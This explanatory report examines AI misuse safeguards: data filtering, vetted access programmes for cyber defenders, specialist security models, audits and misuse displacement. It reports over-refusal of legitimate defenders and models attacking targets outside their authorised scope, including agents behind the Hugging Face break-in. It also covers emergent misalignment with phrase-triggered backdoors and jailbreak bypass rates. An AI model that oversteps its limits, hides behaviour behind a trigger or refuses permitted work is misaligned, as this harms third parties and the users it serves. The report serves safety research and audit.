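The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on conversation classifiers, but can try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

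Like a conversation classifier, their filter applies a check that needs little computing before one that needs more. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers compiled with a language model from 24,453 scientific documents. Over 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small text classifier scores the rest, and the filter removes those above a threshold. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

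The researchers also tried removing every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the main training data and 9.36 per cent of the material for the final training stage. Using the text classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent, so nearly half of the flagged documents were kept. A false alarm does less harm here than in a conversation, because the model loses one article among hundreds of millions and no user receives a refusal. But if the filter removes too much ordinary biology, the model will be worse at biology for everyone.

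To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions about biology that is not itself dangerous but could contribute to a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

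Filtering had a clearer advantage when researchers tried to train the knowledge back into the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. Even further training unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it does not show how the models would respond to an attacker with far more data and computing power.

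Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when given the relevant scientific abstract. A model with a search tool could find such material itself. Circuit breaking reduced this problem. The two methods together protected better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

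O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger in such cases, because a person who has the document, or can search for it, can read it without help. This is true of simple facts but less reassuring for a long technical procedure, where a novice might need the model to explain the document and correct mistakes. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the same weakness could even be useful, since the developer could supply sensitive documents only to approved users.

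The experiment was also limited to small models, trained only until the unfiltered one answered about half of the original test questions correctly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Answering factual questions is also a rough measure of the ability to carry out laboratory work. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge with little extra computation and make it hard to restore, but not that it would prevent someone from making a weapon, particularly if they could use an unfiltered model instead.

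A developer can change a conversation classifier's threshold in an afternoon, but correcting a mistake in the training data may require retraining the model, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. It therefore makes sense to train a small model on the filtered data and test its answers on the risk area before paying to train the large one.

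## Giving vetted users a specialist model

A classifier that blocks high-risk security work also stops professionals who have permission to do it. A restricted specialist model is one way to help them.

### How often safeguards refuse defenders

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes how a team at Scale Labs measured these refusals in 2,390 real exchanges between defenders and language models. The exchanges came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests outright and answered some others too vaguely to be useful.

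| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (closing openings an attacker could use) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". People reading logs seldom need these words, which may be why the models never refused their requests. The tasks themselves could also explain some of the difference, since a request containing "payload" is more likely to involve something dangerous.

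Students who explained that they had permission did no better. When the team rewrote requests to remove phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the word counts because the task stayed the same. But it comes from a student contest, and companies have released several new models since Campbell published the results in March. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates.

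A user's claim to have permission is weak evidence, since an attacker can type the same words. Campbell wants the system around the model to supply proof of authorisation instead. This requires someone to check the user before the conversation begins.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for security professionals that it launched in May 2026. In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for everyday defence and Daybreak Red for more aggressive work such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's agreement. OpenAI sets out which models each tier opens up:

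| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
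| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue covers most of the tasks the students were refused help with, including malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, with rare exceptions. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could improve security more widely. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

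Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Some safeguards remain even in Red.

Fernhill could apply for Blue so that its engineers can review their own code. For a full penetration test, it would probably hire a security firm with Red access. Fernhill could authorise the firm to attack Fernhill's servers, but not the computers of the company that supplies its general-purpose model. The firm's model would need to stay off the supplier's computers even if they offered the easiest way into the chatbot.

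### GPT-6 Cyber and its test results

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra that it had trained further to find and confirm vulnerabilities while staying within the limits a researcher sets. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), it was the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and only selected Red customers could use it at first. OpenAI gave the model its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", which it had also given Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model with this rating can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

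EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of the ability to exploit software flaws, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older model came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two specialists differ in both starting model and security training, and the 16-point gain could come from either.

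After July's Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, the company built a test of whether a model attacks systems outside its assignment. As Riley describes it, the model gets a difficult assignment on a network whose supporting services are deliberately easy to break into, and any attack on those services counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07 per cent of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51 per cent. With the instructions OpenAI uses in the released product, GPT-6 Cyber's rate was zero.

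A rate of 0.07 per cent is about one violation in 1,400 runs, so the test must have included at least roughly that many. If OpenAI ran it 1,400 times with the instructions and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. A security team that gave the model 10,000 tasks like those in the test could then see up to about 20 attacks on the wrong target. Ordinary work should include fewer situations that could lead to a violation, but some of them are missing from OpenAI's test.

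Astra's results are a reason for caution about these low figures. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Astra went beyond the authorised target at a rate of 0 per cent, against 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, Astra often tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders, though it usually wrote that the tool results were fabricated. A model can apparently learn to leave easy neighbouring servers alone and still attack a software maintainer who stands between it and its goal. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, so someone should test it in those scenarios too.

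The clearest sign that the model helps defenders comes from work on real software. OpenAI says its researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. EconoTimes found that Mozilla's security notice credits OpenAI staff for some entries but does not give a total of 81. Riley reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

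OpenAI's researchers also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, developed 948 working exploits and sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. A working exploit helps maintainers see which flaws are urgent, but anyone who steals it before users receive the repair can use it to attack them. The benefit therefore depends on both the model and how quickly maintainers can check and release the repairs.

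### Special training or special permission

GPT-6 Cyber combines further training in a field with access that OpenAI denies to most people. If most of its usefulness comes from the access, a company could skip the specialist model and relax the safeguards on its general model for approved users.

#### Willingness to help

For the previous generation, a fairly direct comparison exists because GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol share a starting model. Axios gives the share of advanced security requests that each one answered:

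- Sol with standard safeguards: 1.5 per cent
- Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2 per cent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95 per cent

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around Sol but left the model unchanged. The improvement was tiny, most likely because Sol had learned to refuse these requests and continued to do so without the filters. Further training produced the larger improvement, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to improve specialised skills and to refuse less. A company that wants to help experts with the most sensitive tasks may therefore have to change the model, even if the model already has the necessary skill.

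#### Ability

Specialised training seems to matter much less for what the newest models can do. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, the firm that also supplies test environments, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model broke into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

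Moving to a better general model made a larger difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. On simulated attacks with several stages, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent, but Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. The difficulty labels are only predictions, and Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges (17 per cent) than on "Easy" ones (14 per cent), so the totals are more informative than the results for each group.

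The UK AI Security Institute then tested how far general models could get without safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

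| General model, cyber safeguards off | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would still be very high. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The test shows that these models can get through a well-built network on their own, but not how often they would succeed against a company that was watching for intruders.

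OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, about two weeks after GPT-6 Cyber, and Astra took over the network in little more than a third of the time its predecessor needed. This is good evidence that a model does not have to be a specialist to be dangerous or useful in cybersecurity. The published results do not include GPT-6 Cyber, so the specialist may still be better. But a developer that relies on specialist models has to repeat the training whenever a stronger general model appears, or approved defenders may end up with the weaker tool.

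#### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic requires permission to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. It released both on 9 November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Riley reports that in October the company had also reorganised its vetting programme for security work into three tiers.

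Under this arrangement, approved users get improvements as soon as the general model does, and evaluators can study one model with its safeguards on and off without working out what extra training has changed. But the developer can't teach the restricted version habits that its users need, such as keeping to a list of authorised targets, without also teaching them to the general model.

Even when a specialist model is restricted to vetted users, the safeguards on the public model still have to stop attackers, unless only the specialist has the dangerous skills. Irregular's comparison suggests that someone who defeated Astra's safeguards would get much of what GPT-6 Cyber can do, just as someone who defeated Fable's would get the abilities of Mythos.

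The results so far favour trying permission first and adding training where it solves a problem that permission cannot. A developer could test whether it does by giving the general and specialist models the same tasks, tools and budget, and running each with its safeguards on and off. If the specialist is better only with the safeguards on, the general model probably does worse because it refuses tasks, not because it lacks skill. If the specialist is better in both conditions, the extra training has probably added ability too.

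### How narrow training can change a model's wider behaviour

Further training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the subject of the training. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

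The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, which best brought out the problem, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including praise for human enslavement by AI. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the eight selected questions.

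Two comparison models help explain the result. One was trained on secure code and stayed normal. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but with examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and it also showed almost no hostile behaviour. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The training examples seem to have had a broader effect when they showed an assistant deceiving someone who trusted it.

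The researchers also made a model that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its hostile answers to unrelated questions also appeared mostly when the phrase was present. An evaluator who did not know the phrase could have tested the model at length and found little wrong.

Later studies found the effect in other models and subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters was affected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a 2026 version of the original study by Betley and colleagues, reported a rate of about 50 per cent on the selected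 questions for the more capable GPT-4.1.

None of these experiments tested a commercial specialist model. The researchers trained on consistently bad behaviour and did not add the safety training developers normally use. A model trained to write exploits at researchers' request is more like the model in the security-class comparison than the deceptive assistant. The problem may also be fairly easy to fix once noticed, since OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

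The risk is greatest when a company trains its own specialist model on data it has not checked carefully. A hospital that trained a model on old medical advice, much of it wrong, could find that it behaves badly even in conversations unrelated to medicine. Before release, the company should ask the original model and the specialist the same few hundred questions on subjects outside the field, such as money, relationships and the user's own safety, and compare the answers. It should then repeat the comparison with the standing instructions and typical wording of real use, in case these trigger behaviour that plain questions do not.

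### What an auditor should check

The safety of a restricted model depends on the procedure for restricting access to it. An auditor can test most of that procedure without using the model's dangerous abilities.

#### Admissions

The auditor should draw a random sample of approved applications and have someone repeat each identity check from the original evidence. If 5 per cent of approvals were faulty, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty approval. The auditor can also submit applications from invented companies, with the knowledge of the developer's senior management, and see whether staff approve them.

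The auditor should also review rejected applications. One of OpenAI's criteria, "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", favours large security firms. A town council or small clinic may have nobody who can write a convincing application, even though it may be an easier target for attackers. Daybreak Blue is more accessible to such applicants, but the auditor should still count how many apply, how many succeed and how long they wait.

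#### Stolen and shared accounts

According to EconoTimes, users of GPT-6 Cyber must verify their identity, and their organisations must use a central login that requires a second proof of identity. By default, the model accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little against an approved employee who sells access or an intruder who has taken over a computer inside the approved network.

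The auditor can test whether a valid key works from an unapproved address and whether an account still works after its owner has left the company. To find shared accounts, the auditor can look for accounts that are active around the clock or used on many unrelated targets. Neither pattern proves misuse, because security firms run automated tools overnight and have many clients. Someone therefore has to ask the customer.

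#### Logs

Each request should be traceable to a named person, a target and the target owner's written permission for the test. OpenAI says it monitors for activity beyond a user's authorisation, but a request about a piece of code may not show whose computers run it. The auditor should find out how often the monitoring staff can identify the target.

A staged test of the monitoring gives better evidence than a description of it. An approved customer could agree to have one employee ask the model to attack a decoy server that is not on the list of authorised targets. The auditor would measure how long someone at the developer took to notice and respond. A few such tests cannot establish a detection rate, but it would be useful to learn that the developer had missed even one.

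The logs need strong protection because they may describe unrepaired flaws. Some customers want the developer to keep no records of their requests. Daybreak approval does not include this option by default, and OpenAI requires a special arrangement for safety checks on GPT-6 Cyber projects that have it. The auditor should confirm that the arrangement leaves enough evidence to investigate an attack.

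#### Behaviour outside authorised targets

Models do not reliably stay within written limits. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI says the institute still recorded 19 events in which models exceeded their limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

An auditor should therefore test the model with several kinds of forbidden shortcuts, all inside an isolated network. These might include an unprotected server, a supplier's password left in a file, and a simulated colleague who could be tricked into granting access. At least one task should have no permitted solution, so that the only acceptable response is to stop and report failure. The audit report should give results with and without the developer's safety instructions, alongside the general model's results on the same tasks.

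#### Withdrawal of access

A developer may need to cut off a customer within minutes. The auditor can test how quickly it does this by asking it to close a test account without warning the staff responsible, then sending harmless requests from that account until they stop working. The test should cover every way of reaching the model. For example, OpenAI offers Daybreak models through its own products and Amazon's cloud service, and a customer whose account is closed on one might still have access through the other.

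The developer should also set rules for when to withdraw access, who can do so at night, and whether a suspected customer keeps access during an investigation. Closing the account does not recover exploits the customer has already downloaded, so the logs should show which flaws those exploits use. The developer can then warn the affected software makers the same day.

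## Measuring whether the threat fell or moved

When a developer blocks a dangerous use of its model, some people give up and others find another way to do the same harm. The developer can seldom tell from its own records how many people are in each group.

### How misuse can move

If a chatbot refuses to write a program that steals passwords, the person who asked still has several options, and each would leave traces in a different place.

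| Where the misuse goes | Example | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | The person asks a rival chatbot with weaker filters | The rival |
| An open-weight model | The person downloads a model and removes its safeguards | Often nobody until an attack |
| Another method | The person buys ready-made malware | Police and security firms |
| A less protected target | The person gives up on a bank and attacks a small clinic | The clinic |
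| An unguarded risk area | The person turns to fake invoices, which the malware classifier ignores | The same provider, if it looks for fraud |

An attacker can also keep using the same model through someone else's account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. If a banned user buys resold access, their activity may look to the provider like ordinary traffic from another account.

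Harm to users can move too, without any bad intent. If Fernhill's health chatbot shows its helpline message too often, a distressed teenager may switch to a general chatbot that has no crisis safeguards. Fernhill would then record fewer crisis messages and could mistake the drop for an improvement.

### Why some misuse stops

Switching to another tool takes time and some skill, and the new tool may give worse results. That may be enough to stop someone who asked on impulse, but a criminal group that makes its living from attacks will probably switch anyway.

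Price is unlikely to deter many of them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

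Running a large model privately is harder. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker can rent suitable machines or pay a hosting company to run the model, but either option leaves a bill and perhaps a record.

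The loss of quality depends on the task. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The gap can be much wider on the hardest work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint American and British government test of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The most severe outcome was the model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

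Safeguards on a frontier model are more likely to stop an attacker who needs a new way into a well-defended system than one looking for old, unpatched flaws. According to the NCSC, the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 used only known weaknesses, and a cheap open model may be good enough for those.

Delaying misuse is useful even if it eventually moves elsewhere. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Evaluators should therefore measure displacement more than once, because a safeguard may displace very little misuse in its second month and much more in its eighth, when an open model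 has caught up.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because people raise the same objection to better locks, street lighting and police patrols. The best-known review, *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects, which make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 observations, because one evaluation could cover several places or kinds of displacement.

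Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion of benefit, a fall in crime beyond the protected place, in 27 per cent. About half showed neither. The 26 per cent is the share of observations with any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Where displacement did appear, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the project, according to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

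According to the center, two reviewers produced these figures by independently recording whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a weaker test than showing that the project caused either. The center therefore recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of measure in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a review of police operations concentrated on small areas. They concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefit was more likely, although they could not test all their findings statistically.

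These results are a good reason to reject the assumption that all blocked misuse goes elsewhere, but they do not measure how much AI misuse does. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn the streets, whereas a chatbot user can open a rival service in a minute. One skilled person can also strip the safeguards from an open model and share the result with thousands of others, which has no close equivalent in burglary.

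### Calculating how much moved

The criminologists' method transfers to AI better than their percentages do. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares three areas before and after a safeguard:

- A is the protected area.
- B is a nearby area to which crime might move.
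- C is a control, which should follow general trends but be out of reach of both the safeguard and any displacement.

With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula is:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The denominator measures how well the safeguard worked in A, and the numerator measures the change in B. Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere, such as a general rise in crime.

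| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in A relative to C |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | B improved even more than A |
| Between 0 and 1 | B improved, but less than A |
| 0 | B did not change relative to C |
| Between −1 and 0 | Part of the gain in A moved to B |
| Below −1 | B lost more than A gained |

The quotient has these meanings only if crime in A fell relative to C. If it did not, the quotient should not be calculated, because there is no gain for displacement to offset.

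#### An invented case

A company adds a fraud classifier to its chatbot. Investigators count scam campaigns written with that chatbot (A), campaigns written with an open-weight model on a popular hosting service (B), and old-fashioned telephone scams (C).

| | Quarter before | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| A: protected chatbot | 200 | 80 |
| B: hosted open model | 50 | 110 |
| C: telephone scams | 1,000 | 1,000 |

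The change is 80/1,000 − 200/1,000 = −0.12 for A, the chatbot, and 110/1,000 − 50/1,000 = 0.06 for B, the hosted model. The quotient is 0.06 / −0.12 = −0.5. The chatbot produced 120 fewer campaigns, but the hosted model produced 60 more, so half of the reduction was displaced.

The result depends heavily on C. If telephone scams had risen to 1,200, investigators would attribute part of the increase in B to a general rise in fraud, and the quotient would be about −0.31. If telephone scams had fallen to 800, it would be about −0.88. Telephone scams would also be a poor control if many blocked fraudsters switched to them.

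If each campaign occurs independently, random variation alone gives a 95 per cent range of about −0.8 to −0.2. With a tenth as many campaigns in every group, the range would run from below −1 to above zero, too wide to show whether the fraud had moved or fallen everywhere. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since one gang may run many campaigns.

A change in detection can look like displacement. Suppose the hosting service had 167 scam campaigns in both quarters, but better monitoring raised the share it caught from 30 to 66 per cent. Its count would rise from 50 to 110 although no campaigns had moved there. It is just as easy to miss real displacement. If another 60 campaigns moved to privately run models that investigators could not see, the true quotient would be −1, and the classifier would have prevented no campaigns overall.

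#### Choosing the areas

The original method assumes that crime moves over physical distance. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing Redevelopment Sites*, studied five rebuilt housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. For B, Cahill drew two rings around each site, one out to 1,000 feet and the other out to 2,000 feet. For C, Cahill used similar housing that had not been rebuilt. The Milwaukee results were mixed, with displacement in some comparisons. The Washington results consistently pointed to diffusion of benefit.

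For AI, the nearest equivalent of distance is how hard it is to switch to another system. Another commercial chatbot would be in the first ring, an open model on a hosting service in the second, and a privately run model further out. Investigators should calculate the quotient for each ring over several periods and publish all the results, so that a company can't report only the ring and period that make its safeguard look best.

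Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive. It can indicate whether crime may have moved, but a value of −0.5 does not prove that the safeguard caused the rise in B. Proving that would require following particular offenders or comparing many places that introduced the safeguard at different times.

### Who holds the figures

Nobody currently holds all three sets of figures for AI misuse.

| Area | Useful data | Who holds it | Main problem |
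|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirmed misuse of the protected model | Its provider | The provider misses users who learn to avoid detection |
| B, other providers | Confirmed misuse of their models | Each provider | Companies define and detect misuse differently |
| B, open models on hosting services | Account and payment records, and sometimes prompts | Hosting companies | Many may not look for misuse |
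| B, privately run models | Traces left in attacks | Victims, police and security firms | Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used |
| C | A similar crime that the safeguard can't affect | Police, banks and national cyber agencies | AI may be changing that crime too |

Even the figures for A depend on how misuse is counted. A provider that counts blocked requests will record more misuse after it installs a stricter classifier, while one that counts only successful misuse may record less because attackers have learned to disguise their requests. Providers should use the same definition and detection method in both periods, ideally by having reviewers apply the new method to a sample of old conversations. The method should also be separate from the safeguard it assesses, because otherwise the count would also omit anything the classifier misses.

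### Evidence that alternatives exist

There is strong evidence that a user blocked by one model can turn to another. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either peaceful or harmful purposes. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in both fields.

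Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The refusals are impressive as a safeguard but leave the comparison of cyber skill incomplete. UK AISI partly filled this gap when it found GLM-5.2 comparable to slightly older Claude models. GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to block UK AISI's tests.

Z.ai can filter requests on its own service, but not on other people's computers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tested GLM-5.2, points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those resist jailbreak prompts.

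The successor, GLM-5.3, is stronger. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this contrast, but CAISI's separate assessment also found GLM-5.3 highly capable.

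A blocked user may be able to jailbreak a closed model instead of switching to an open one. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Some commentators conclude that restricting a single model is now largely pointless. Their argument is strong for routine attacks but much weaker for attacks that need the best available model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open-weight models have become extremely useful for many offensive tasks, but its example, Kimi 2.5, was worse than leading closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

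### Evidence that people switched

To show displacement, an investigator would need evidence that a person or group tried a guarded service, was refused or banned, and then used something else for the same purpose. The tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 did not cover this.

The clearest documented cases involve defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It adds that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from the writer's own team. Safeguards can therefore push people to an open model, even in an emergency. Vetted access such as OpenAI's Daybreak might prevent some of this switching. Switching by criminals is harder to document because, unlike defenders, they seldom explain their choices publicly.

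The evidence about attackers, such as the NCSC's account of cheap open models and resold access, mostly shows that they use AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the security firm CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. One group gave an agent very vague instructions for attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation handled database queries.

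Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said that some attackers use older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are "easy to overcome". If the model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. This suggests that weak safeguards are part of the attraction, and it is the closest his account comes to evidence of displacement. These models are also cheap and easy to get, so some groups might have chosen them even if closed models never refused requests.

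The timing does not settle the matter either. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record rate at which companies were repairing software. Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September. Stronger open models had appeared over the summer, but so had other possible causes. In a November report, Martin named Artex as the hacking framework getting the most attention and said the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

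New attackers may also have started, or existing ones may have replaced manual work with AI. Attacks that use open models would then rise even if nobody had left a guarded service. The NCSC's account has no control group and does not track individual attackers, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes it harder for investigators to recognise a group by its tools. A group that moved from a closed model to an open one could therefore be mistaken for two.

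A provider can describe in its threat reports what an attacker did on its service, often in detail, but it loses sight of that attacker after a ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a summary of Anthropic's first year of threat reports, notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may avoid them for this reason. The reports are good evidence that AI helps less skilled attackers do more, but a fall in reported cases would not show that those attackers had stopped.

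The evidence so far makes some displacement of cyberattacks likely, but nobody can responsibly put a percentage on it.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough before anyone has counted displaced attacks. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could build one:

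1. A red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade them.
2. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", a calculation of how far the extra effort discourages misuse.
3. After release, the developer updates the estimate as new information arrives, which gives it a continuous measure of risk.
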